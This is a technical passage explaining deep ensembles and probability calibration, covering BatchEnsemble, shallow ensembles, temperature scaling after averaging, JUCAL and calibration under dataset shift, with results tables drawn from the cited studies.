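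By the same algebra, if V is the variance between training runs, averaging M networks reduces it to V/M, so the expected improvement over a single network is V · (1 − 1/M). Two networks give half of the possible improvement, five give 80% and ten give 90%.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' results on ImageNet follow this formula closely. With V = 0.0465, it reproduces their Brier scores for all ten ensemble sizes to three decimals:

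| Networks | Error rate | Log loss | Brier score | Brier score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

A better Brier score doesn't guarantee that the averaged probabilities are calibrated, since the improvement can come from refinement.

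### The original regression results

The 2016 experiments also covered ten regression datasets, using small networks with one hidden layer. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared an ensemble of five with published results for dropout networks. These are five of the ten datasets, with the root mean squared error as a measure of accuracy:

| Dataset | Log loss, dropout | Log loss, ensemble | Error, dropout | Error, ensemble |
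|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Yacht | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| Protein | 2.89 | 2.83 | 4.36 | 4.71 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −0.95 | −1.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 3.06 | 5.23 | 6.03 |

The ensemble had the lower log loss on eight of the ten datasets but the lower squared error on only two, although several differences were within the margins of error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suspect that accuracy suffered because they trained the networks on the log loss, which gives errors less weight where the predicted variance is large. Their results partly support this. Five networks trained on squared error alone had lower errors on the energy data (1.61) and the protein data (4.49), but a much higher error on the yacht data (2.78).

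Networks trained on squared error don't predict a variance, so an ensemble of them can estimate uncertainty only from how much their predictions disagree, and that estimate was far too small. On the protein data, the ensemble's log loss was 41, compared with 2.83 for the full recipe. On a dataset of songs and their release years, its 80% intervals contained only 20% of the outcomes. A single network that predicted a variance did much better than an ensemble of five that didn't on nearly all the datasets, so the variance output is worth keeping in a regression ensemble.

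### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many parameters as one network, so its advantage might be due to size alone. A larger single network isn't an obvious substitute, because Guo and colleagues found that wider and deeper networks were worse calibrated.

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of the same type. Both had Brier scores of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images collected in the same way. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Their per-image improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as the correlation between two equally good ensembles.

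Abe and colleagues chose these two models because they perform equally well, so the comparison shows that a larger network can match an ensemble, but not what resources that takes. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) compares models with equal numbers of parameters. Its theory covers random-feature models, simplified networks where training adjusts only the last layer, and bounds the difference between an ensemble of M models with D features each and a single model with M·D features. In its experiments with deep networks, ensembles and larger single networks also performed about the same.

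An ensemble therefore has no special property that a single network lacks, at least in these tests on image classifiers. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve an existing network, because a single network that matches an ensemble can be hard to train. Training a network with well-chosen settings four more times requires no new design decisions.

### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

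Bayesian statistics starts with a prior distribution over possible network weights and uses the training data to update it to a *posterior*. The prediction is the average of the predictions from all possible weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a deep network.

*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) shows that replacing the posterior with M equal spikes, one at each trained network's weights, gives a deep ensemble. If the training loss includes a penalty on squared weights, which corresponds to a normal prior, each network's weights are at a local peak of the posterior. Averaging over the spikes gives the mixture formula above.

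The approximation is crude. Real peaks have width, and ignoring it understates the epistemic uncertainty. Hoffmann and Elster therefore widen the spikes for the last layer's weights after training, which increases the epistemic uncertainty. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) objects that equal weights treat all the peaks as equally probable, and that several networks may end up at the same peak. In Abe and colleagues' example of exact Bayesian inference, the variance was higher on unfamiliar data even at equal noise levels, but the disagreement in their ensembles was not.

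Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the method as non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and moves towards a single best model as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining its members, which can work better when none of them is true.

More faithful Bayesian approximations haven't clearly improved on plain deep ensembles. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares plain ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks. The Bayesian versions were generally better with few members, but with ten or more, plain ensembles were better on data like the training data. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) divides a fixed number of training passes among the members. Some ensemble sizes beat Bayesian averaging, even though its sampling time didn't count toward the budget.

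### BatchEnsemble

A deep ensemble multiplies the cost of training, storage and prediction by M. *BatchEnsemble*, introduced by Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, reduces the storage by letting all members share one weight matrix W per layer. Member i has only two vectors of its own, r_i and s_i, and its weights are

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. In practice, you multiply the layer's inputs by r_i, apply W, and multiply the outputs by s_i, so one pass can process all members together. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need about 1,049,000 weights. BatchEnsemble needs about 266,000, only 1.6% more than a single network.

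The vectors restrict how the members can differ. For example, if one member doubles the weight from input 1 to output 1 but leaves the weights from input 1 to output 2 and from input 2 to output 1 unchanged, it has to halve the weight from input 2 to output 2.

Wen and colleagues reported that BatchEnsemble was nearly as accurate as a full ensemble. On CIFAR-100, a single network reached 78.3%, BatchEnsemble with four members 80.3% and four separate networks 81.0%. BatchEnsemble also predicted three times as fast as the full ensemble. However, they trained it for 50% more passes over the training data than the single network, because each member saw only part of each batch.

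In January 2026, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found hardly any benefit. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used four members, or four random passes for dropout:

| | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE | Parameters (millions) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | 11.2 | 15 min |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 11.2 | 18 min |
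| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 11.2 | 61 min |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 44.7 | 75 min |

BatchEnsemble took almost as long to train as the deep ensemble, because every member processed every image. Its members also made nearly identical predictions, with a disagreement of 0.002 compared with 0.037 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller test on MNIST, even the BatchEnsemble members' weights were almost the same.

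Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the better 2020 results largely to wider networks and longer training. The single network in the 2020 comparison was just as wide, so width can't be the whole explanation, but the extra training passes may have contributed.

Blørstad and colleagues then reached the opposite conclusion for tables and time series. With ten members, BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles on most measures and sometimes beat them. On a census dataset, it had 7,584 parameters, compared with 46,100 for the deep ensemble. They suspect that convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image, make it harder for members to differ, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain the MNIST result, since that network had no convolutions.

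In some of their tests, there was also little room for any ensemble to improve on a single network. On two of the three classification datasets, the single network had about the same Brier score and ECE as the ensembles, and on the California data it was the best calibrated. Together, the two studies leave it unclear when BatchEnsemble works, so it makes sense to measure how much its members disagree before relying on it, because members that hardly ever disagree are effectively a single network that took longer to train.

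### Shallow ensembles

A *shallow ensemble* has many members, which share every layer of the network except the last. *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles* (Kellner and Ceriotti, 2024) proposed this version for models in chemistry and materials science. These models typically predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the slope of that energy gives the forces on the atoms.

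All the copies train together. The mean of their outputs serves as μ in the Gaussian log-likelihood loss, and the variance serves as σ². Training therefore adjusts the disagreement between copies to match the size of the errors, whereas in a deep ensemble the disagreement is a by-product of training the models separately. The extra last layers add almost no computation to training or prediction if you need only energies. *Errors that matter* (2026) cites Kellner and Ceriotti as showing that the resulting error estimates are as accurate as those of independently trained models.

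*How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on five materials. A score of 0% means the method did no better than stating the same uncertainty for every case, and 100% means it stated the exact size of every error, which no real model could do. For energies, the scores ranged from 5% to 74%.

Good energy uncertainties didn't guarantee good force uncertainties. For an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at moderate temperatures, the force uncertainties scored −598%. Rescaling them by a separate factor raised the score only to −42%, because the model was overconfident for boron and fluorine atoms but not for the others. Including the force uncertainties in the training loss raised the score to 60%.

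Training on forces removes much of the time saved by copying only the last layer, because each copy needs its own gradient calculation. With 32 copies, each pass through the training data took about 3, 7 or 17 times as long as for a single model, depending on the architecture. Schäfer and colleagues cut total training time by up to 96%, with little loss of quality, by training first with the energy loss, which is faster to compute, and then fine-tuning the whole model with the energy and force losses.

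Fine-tuning only the last layers takes even less compute, but it can fail. Schäfer and colleagues tried it on an ionic-liquid model that they had first trained on squared error. The energy score was −138%, compared with 66% after fine-tuning the whole network. The shared layers had given some unusual low-density arrangements almost the same internal features as ordinary ones, so no set of last layers could assign the unusual ones a higher uncertainty.

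## Calibrating an ensemble

An average of calibrated models is usually underconfident. Suppose two classes are equally common, and two models each receive a different clue about the class. Each clue is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each model assigns 80% probability to the class its clue indicates, so both models are perfectly calibrated. When both clues indicate class 1, the average is also 80%. But each clue multiplies the odds of class 1 by four, so the combined odds are 16 to 1 and the true probability is 16/17, or about 94%.

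| Models' probabilities for class 1 | Share of cases | Average | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 32% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 34% | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The averaged prediction has an ECE of 0.096, although each model has an ECE of zero. Its Brier score is still better than the individual models' (0.131 against 0.160), because averaging improves refinement more than it worsens calibration.

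Now suppose both models are overconfident and give 94% to the class their clue points to. Their average is then 94% when they agree and 50% when they disagree, which is perfectly calibrated. Averaging lowers confidence in both examples, but this improves calibration only when the individual models are overconfident.

The networks in a deep ensemble learn from the same training data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between models trained on independent data. If all the networks made identical predictions, averaging would not change the prediction.

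### How much confidence averaging removes

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, worked out the size of the effect for two classes. They compare a model's Brier score with the score it would expect if its own probabilities were right:

D = E[(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

D is zero for a calibrated model, positive if the model is overconfident on balance and negative if it is underconfident. Let V be the variance between the members' probabilities, averaged over all inputs. Averaging lowers the Brier score by V, as the previous section showed, and it also raises p(1 − p) by V. Therefore

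D(average) = (mean D of the members) − 2V

If the members are calibrated and at least two of them differ, D is negative, so the average can't be calibrated.

The same happens in regression. Averaging lowers the squared error by the amount of disagreement between the predicted means, while the ensemble's variance formula adds that amount to the stated variance. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three forecasts, each with an expected variance of 3.5. Disagreement raises the average's variance by 0.67 to 4.17, but its expected squared error is only 2.83, so its stated standard deviation is about 21% too large.

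Forecasters knew of this problem long before deep ensembles. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a 2004 proof by Hora that no average of two different calibrated density forecasts is calibrated. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), Hora also showed that averaging can improve calibration if the forecasts are overconfident. One remedy from this literature, the *beta-transformed linear pool*, passes the averaged distribution through an adjustable increasing curve, much as one would recalibrate a single regression model.

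### Why a more accurate ensemble must be underconfident

*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) starts from the fact that an ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, for any input and any number of classes. This is because the ensemble's confidence is the average probability that the members assign to the ensemble's top class, and no member assigns that class a higher probability than it assigns to its own top class.

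From this they prove a limit on accuracy. Call a model *calibrated on average* if its mean confidence over the whole dataset equals its accuracy. This is a weak condition, which every top-label calibrated model meets. Suppose all the members and the ensemble meet it. Then

ensemble accuracy = ensemble's mean confidence ≤ members' mean confidence = members' mean accuracy

so the ensemble is no more accurate than its members are on average. The result also holds for weighted averages.

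People build ensembles because they are more accurate than single networks. When an ensemble is more accurate than its members, either the ensemble or some of its members must be miscalibrated. If the members are calibrated on average and the ensemble is five points more accurate, its mean confidence is at least five points too low. This doesn't mean that calibration reduces accuracy.

The limit applies only to the confidence in the predicted class. If every member's mean probability for each class equals the frequency of that class, the ensemble's does too. You therefore can't detect the underconfidence by comparing mean class probabilities with class frequencies.

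Wu and Gales constructed ten perfectly calibrated models for an artificial problem with four classes. Each model divided a million examples into random pairs and gave both examples in a pair the average of their true probabilities. The average of the ten models' predictions had a calibration error of about 0.07. It would have been calibrated if all ten had used the same pairs, but different pairings gave the models different information.

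### The CIFAR-100 experiments

Wu and Gales trained ten networks of each of four types on 45,000 images and fitted temperatures on another 5,000. The last column of the table shows the result of fitting one temperature to the averaged probabilities:

| Network | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, average | ECE, average with one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.1% | 49.2% | 2.9% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
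| DenseNet-100 | 76.0% | 81.3% | 11.7% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 9.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 80.1% | 83.5% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Averaging quadrupled the ECE of the LeNets, which were already close to calibrated, but removed most of the DenseNets' calibration error because they were so overconfident. An ensemble of DenseNet-121s needed no further correction, but finding that out required measuring its calibration.

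Wu and Gales also tried six temperatures, each for a different range of ensemble confidence. This lowered the ECE to 1.3% for DenseNet-100 and 1.2% for the Wide ResNet but didn't help the other two. They chose all their temperatures to minimize the ECE, which isn't a proper scoring rule. For DenseNet-100, the single temperature improved the ECE but raised the log loss from 0.670 to 0.685. It is safer to minimize the log loss, as for a single network.

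### Averaging first and then fitting one temperature

Rahaman and Thiery call their method *pool-then-calibrate*:

1. Average the members' probabilities to get p̄.
2. Replace p̄ by softmax(log p̄ / T). This is ordinary temperature scaling with log-probabilities as the logits.
3. Choose the T that minimizes the log loss on the calibration set.

In the example with two clues, a temperature of T = 0.5 raises a predicted probability of 0.8 to 0.94 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which makes the ensemble perfectly calibrated. The best temperature was below 1 in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, whereas an overconfident single network needs a temperature above 1.

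They concentrated on small datasets, where training 30 networks is cheap. The image counts below include the calibration images:

| Dataset | Images | For calibration | ECE, single | ECE, average | ECE, pool-then-calibrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 7.3% | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 300 | 5.4% | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 1,000 | 50 | 14.5% | 18.2% | 3.5% |
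| Diabetic retinopathy (eye scans) | 5,000 | 500 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% |

Averaging made the ECE worse on every dataset, although it improved accuracy, log loss and Brier score. Pool-then-calibrate kept the gain in accuracy and improved the log loss further, for example from 1.91 to 1.79 on CIFAR-100. With only fifty calibration images, however, the final ECE on CIFAR-10 varied between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

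The loss of confidence grows with the size of the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the ECE of the plain average rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for 15. Most of the change comes from the first few networks, so a temperature fitted to a small ensemble is wrong for a large one. Adding or removing members therefore requires fitting the temperature again.

### Mixup

The single networks in these tests were unusual because Rahaman and Thiery trained them with *mixup*, a form of data augmentation. Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same random proportion:

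x′ = γx₁ + (1 − γ)x₂ and y′ = γy₁ + (1 − γ)y₂

A training image that blends 70% cat and 30% dog has the label (0.7, 0.3), so the network learns to avoid extreme probabilities. The images it classifies in use are not blended, and it is often underconfident on them.

A single network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images without mixup had an ECE of 20.7% because it was overconfident. Mixup reduced this to 7.0% and raised accuracy from 63.7% to 66.5%. Mixup and averaging each improve the calibration of overconfident networks by lowering confidence, but together they can lower it too much. The average of 30 networks trained with mixup had an ECE of 13.9%. Rahaman and Thiery still recommend using both, because the final temperature can raise confidence again.

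Other methods that average predictions have the same problem. When Rahaman and Thiery trained dropout networks with mixup on all of CIFAR-100, averaging 20 predictions raised the ECE from 4.9% to 9.1%.

### Calibrate the members, the average or both?

A test with the full CIFAR-100 training set and no mixup compares the two orders directly:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
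| Single network, own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Average of networks with their own temperatures | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Pool-then-calibrate | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Calibrating each network separately left the ensemble worse calibrated than not calibrating at all. Wu and Gales's argument explains much of this. The ensemble was 7.6 percentage points more accurate than its nearly calibrated members, so its confidence had to be several points too low.

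You can also scale the members before averaging if you choose the temperature T, shared by all members, to minimize the log loss of their average. This makes each member slightly overconfident, and averaging removes the excess, as in the example with the overconfident models. Rahaman and Thiery found that this method worked about as well as pool-then-calibrate, and Fredsgaard and Schmidt confirmed this in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025).

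Temperature scaling after averaging never changes the predicted class, but scaling before averaging can. Suppose there are two classes, and three members give class 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.57, so the ensemble predicts class 1. If each member is first scaled with T = 0.25, the probabilities become 1.00, 0.16 and 0.16, and the average falls to 0.44, so the ensemble predicts class 2.

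Wu and Gales tested whether it helps to do both. They combined ensembles of several network types with equal weights and applied a temperature to each type's ensemble, to the final average, or to both:

| Temperature applied to | ECE, without LeNet | Log loss, without LeNet | ECE, with LeNet | Log loss, with LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3% | 0.585 | 15.5% | 0.724 |
| Each type | 1.9% | 0.578 | 12.2% | 0.695 |
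| Final average | 1.3% | 0.577 | 2.0% | 0.604 |
| Both | 1.2% | 0.578 | 2.2% | 0.626 |

Correcting the final average was enough. The extra step did harm when the combination included LeNet, probably because it made the inaccurate LeNets more confident and so gave them more influence on the average.

People still use both steps. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) used three language models to sort Reddit posts into four mental-health categories. They scaled each model, averaged the results and then fitted a final temperature of 0.886, which would raise a two-class probability of 0.80 to 0.83. The final ECE was 0.33%. The final temperature was below 1 in every validation fold, so the average of the calibrated models was underconfident here too. On posts from another collection, it was overconfident.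 Which order of the two steps works better can also change with the data, as the next section explains.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found that ensembles predicting El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, were underconfident. Fitting a temperature after averaging brought their ECE back into the range of the single networks.

Calibrating the ensemble's average prediction requires examples that no member has trained on. This rules out the popular scheme in which each member holds out a different part of the data, because every example is then in some member's training set. As a compromise, Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose letting the held-out parts partly overlap. In their tests on images, graphs, tables and text, choosing the temperature and stopping time for the whole ensemble generally worked as well as or better than choosing them for each member.

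### Separate corrections for noise and disagreement

One temperature makes the whole ensemble more or less confident, but it can't distinguish inputs on which the members agree from inputs on which they don't. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, add a second parameter for this. If f_m is the vector of logits from member m and f̄ is the average over all M members, the corrected prediction is

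p = (1/M) · Σ_m softmax([f̄ + c₂(f_m − f̄)] / c₁)

The first parameter, c₁, is a temperature shared by all members and mainly adjusts the aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that each member predicts. The second, c₂, scales the distances between the members' logits and mainly adjusts the epistemic uncertainty, which appears as disagreement among members. The method reduces to scaling all members by one temperature before averaging when c₂ = 1, and all members make the same prediction when c₂ = 0.

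Here are two inputs for an ensemble of two members and two classes, with c₁ = 0.7 and c₂ = 2:

| | Members' logits | Average probability | After JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members agree | 2.0 and 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Members disagree | 1.2 and 6.0 | 0.88 | 0.58 |

For the second input, the mean logit is 3.6. Doubling each member's distance from the mean gives logits of −1.2 and 8.4, and dividing these by 0.7 gives −1.7 and 12. The members' probabilities are then 0.15 and 1.00, which average 0.58. Pool-then-calibrate would give both inputs the same probability at any temperature, because it uses only the average probability, which is 0.88 for both.

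JUCAL fits c₁ and c₂ by trying a coarse grid of values, then a finer grid around the best pair, and keeping the pair with the lowest log loss on the calibration set. The search took less than 13 minutes on ordinary processors, even with 112,000 calibration examples.

### How much JUCAL gains over one temperature

Heiss and colleagues used stored predictions from language models with 17 to 770 million parameters, fine-tuned on six text classification tasks. They built ensembles of 5 and 50 members by repeatedly adding the model that most improved the validation log loss. These are the log losses on the test sets:

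| Dataset | 5 members, no correction | 5, one temperature | 5, JUCAL | 50, one temperature | 50, JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| News | 0.168 | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.142 |
| SST-2 | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| SetFit | 0.547 | 0.543 | 0.497 | 0.531 | 0.497 |
| Tweet | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.468 |
| IMDB | 0.117 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.104 | 0.098 |

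For five-member ensembles, JUCAL gave a log loss between 1% and 17% lower than a single temperature did. It also changed which cases counted as most uncertain, which a single temperature hardly does. On SetFit, a three-class task, the five-member ensemble had to list 2.66 classes on average to include the right one 99% of the time. JUCAL reduced this to 2.24.

The gains were smaller for models fine-tuned on a tenth of the training data. With 50 members, JUCAL tied with a single temperature on the tweets and was very slightly worse on IMDB. Heiss and colleagues emphasize that five members with JUCAL can beat 50 members with a single temperature, using a tenth of the computation at prediction time. The five-member ensemble had the lower log loss on four of the six full datasets but only one of the six reduced ones.

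The results also somewhat support the idea that c₁ and c₂ act on different kinds of uncertainty. For the 50-member ensembles, ten times as much training data reduced the estimated epistemic uncertainty on all six tasks, while the estimated aleatoric uncertainty showed no consistent decrease. Abe and colleagues' results in the previous section are a reason for caution, because disagreement between ensemble members was a poor guide to whether an image was unfamiliar.

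Scaling the members before averaging ranked second overall in these tests but was among the worst methods on ECE. The advantage of pool-then-calibrate may therefore depend on the measure and the ensemble.

Many of the text ensembles mixed different architectures and training settings, so their members probably disagreed more than copies of one network would. Heiss and colleagues also tested ensembles of convolutional networks on images, but they describe the work as preliminary and note that their calibration sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples for each text task. With only a few hundred calibration examples, it makes sense to start with pool-then-calibrate and add c₂ only if it lowers the log loss in cross-validation.

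## Keeping calibration when the data change

A correction is based on how often a network was right on the calibration set. The bounds in earlier sections apply to new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. In practice, the distribution can change when a hospital buys a new scanner, a model goes into use in another country, or users start asking different questions.

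### Why a correction stops working

Suppose a classifier for a disease has only two outputs, 0.8 and 0.2. At the hospital that supplied the calibration set, half of the patients are ill, and both outputs are perfectly calibrated. A screening clinic then uses the same classifier, but only 10% of its patients are ill. These are the numbers for 1,000 patients at each place:

| | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
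|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, output 0.8 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Hospital, output 0.2 | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Clinic, output 0.8 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Clinic, output 0.2 | 20 | 720 | 3% |

The classifier recognizes the disease as well as before, since it still assigns a probability of 0.8 to 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. But a much larger share of the clinic's patients are healthy, so false alarms now outnumber correct ones, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.26. A larger calibration set from the hospital wouldn't reduce this error.

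Calibration can also fail when the mix of inputs changes, because a predicted probability only has to be right on average over the inputs that receive it. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example in which the language model Qwen3-8B answered computer-security questions. Among answers with a predicted 70% to 80% chance of being correct, the average prediction was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. These figures imply that about 39% of the answers followed reasoning that had considered several plausible answers. If harder questions doubled that share, only 59% of the answers would be correct at the same predicted confidence.

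Finally, the relation between inputs and labels can change even when the inputs don't. If doctors adopt a broader definition of the disease, the same scan can get a different label.

### What you can do without new labels

If only the base rate has changed, you can correct the outputs with Bayes' theorem by multiplying the odds of each output by the new base odds divided by the old ones. For the clinic this factor is (1/9)/1 = 1/9, so an output of 0.8, with odds of 4, becomes odds of 4/9, or a probability of 0.31. In Platt scaling, this lowers the shift b by 2.2. Temperature scaling can't make the correction because no temperature moves 0.8 below 0.5.

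You can even estimate the new base rate π from the outputs alone. At the clinic, 26% of patients get an output of 0.8. If the classifier still gives this output to 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, then

0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.26

and π = 0.1. The estimate will be wrong if the clinic's scanner also makes ill patients look different.

If the mix of inputs has changed, you can refit the correction, weighting each calibration example by how common such inputs are in the new data divided by how common they are in the calibration set. In the computer-security example, where unreliable answers became twice as common, each unreliable answer would get a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of about one third. This works only if the true probability of the outcome for each kind of input stays the same and every kind of input in the new data also appears in the calibration set.

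Another option is to calibrate each kind of input separately, so that the model stays calibrated when their proportions change. *Multicalibration* does this for groups that may overlap. It repeatedly finds the combination of group and output with the largest error and replaces that output with the observed frequency. When Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's reasoning to groups based on topic, the Brier score on held-out questions fell by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks. The method protects only against changes in the proportions of the groups you define.

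Unlabelled data can't show which of these assumptions holds. For example, two clinics may have identical scans but different numbers of ill patients.

### What a few new labels add

A hundred labelled cases are enough to reveal a large shift. The accuracy measured on them has a standard error of at most five percentage points, so a gap of 15 points between accuracy and average confidence is unlikely to be due to chance.

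Refitting also takes few labels if you fit few parameters. By the earlier bound of d/(4n), fitting one parameter to 50 examples adds roughly 0.005 or less to the Brier score, whereas keeping the hospital's correction at the clinic adds 0.085. Refitting only the shift b would therefore help after few examples, although the result would be uncertain because only about five of 50 patients would be ill. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for language models answering mathematical questions, isotonic regression was often effective with as few as 50 examples from the same dataset, though the number needed depended on how difficult the dataset was.

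The new examples have to be a random sample of the new cases. If the clinic labels only the cases a doctor found suspicious, the refitted correction will overstate the risk for everyone else. If you have several thousand randomly sampled cases with labels, you can use them as a new calibration set, and the guarantee for histogram binning applies again.

### Artificial corruptions

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five intensities. They fitted temperatures on uncorrupted images and left ensembles of ten networks uncorrected. They also trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements, using the Criteo dataset of 37 million examples,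 and simulated shift by replacing some category codes with random ones.

The table gives the ECE over all corrupted versions of each test set. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Criteo, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
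| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

On images, temperature scaling was better than no correction but fell behind the ensemble as the corruption grew stronger. A single temperature rescales the logits of clear and blurred images by the same factor. Averaging the networks' predictions lowers confidence more where the networks disagree, and they tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under medium or strong corruption, so size alone does not explain the ensemble's advantage. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks.

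Both methods did less well on the advertising data. Temperature scaling made the ECE worse, and the ensemble's ECE was about the same as the single network's. The ensemble still had the best median Brier score, 0.366 compared with 0.385 for the single network.

None of the methods worked well on inputs from unknown classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognize ten classes of bacteria from their DNA and then mixed in DNA from 60 other classes. Even the ensemble, which did best, was correct on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with a confidence of at least 0.9.

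### Real shifts in eight imaging tasks

Artificial corruptions may not resemble the changes in data that occur when a model is in use, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts. Four tasks were medical, with shifts that included new scanners for mammograms, different staining of tissue samples, and new hospitals for chest X-rays and eye scans. The other four used photographs, for example of wild animals at new locations. The team trained six architectures from scratch, fine-tuned four or five pretrained models per task, and compared five training losses and ten post-hoc methods.

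The most effective change for a single network was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration set. This improved calibration under shift on all eight datasets, whichever correction was used. Ordinary temperature scaling with these images was at least as good as a recent energy-based method designed for shift, which also uses unrelated images. When both methods had such images, their results did not differ significantly. Adding about one texture image for every ten calibration images was a good compromise for most methods and datasets.

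The texture images probably help by making the correction more cautious. None of the network's classes is right for them, so high confidence on them is always a mistake. Shifted data usually make a network overconfident, and the extra caution offsets part of that error, but it can worsen calibration on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues observed this trade-off on five of the eight datasets, and the ECE on familiar images was sometimes substantially higher.

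How much caution is worthwhile depends on how often you expect shifted data. The Brier score on a mix of familiar and shifted cases is the average of the scores on each kind, weighted by how common it is. If adding the texture images raises the Brier score by 0.002 on familiar cases and lowers it by 0.010 on shifted ones, they are worth adding when more than one case in six is shifted.

Fine-tuned pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction was used. In a further test, this advantage came from the pretraining rather than the models' larger size. The texture images also helped these models.

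Without a post-hoc correction, the best change to the training loss combined label smoothing, which replaces the label 1 with a slightly lower target, with a penalty on confident predictions. This halved the ECE under shift on two of the photograph datasets compared with ordinary training. After a post-hoc correction, no loss was consistently better than the ordinary log loss.

### Correcting an ensemble before or after averaging

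On familiar data, the evidence in the previous section mostly favoured fitting one temperature after averaging (pool-then-calibrate). However, Roschewitz and colleagues combined random sets of three models from their collection and found that giving each model its own temperature before averaging consistently led to a lower ECE on the shifted test sets. On familiar data, fitting the temperature after averaging was better on five of the eight datasets.

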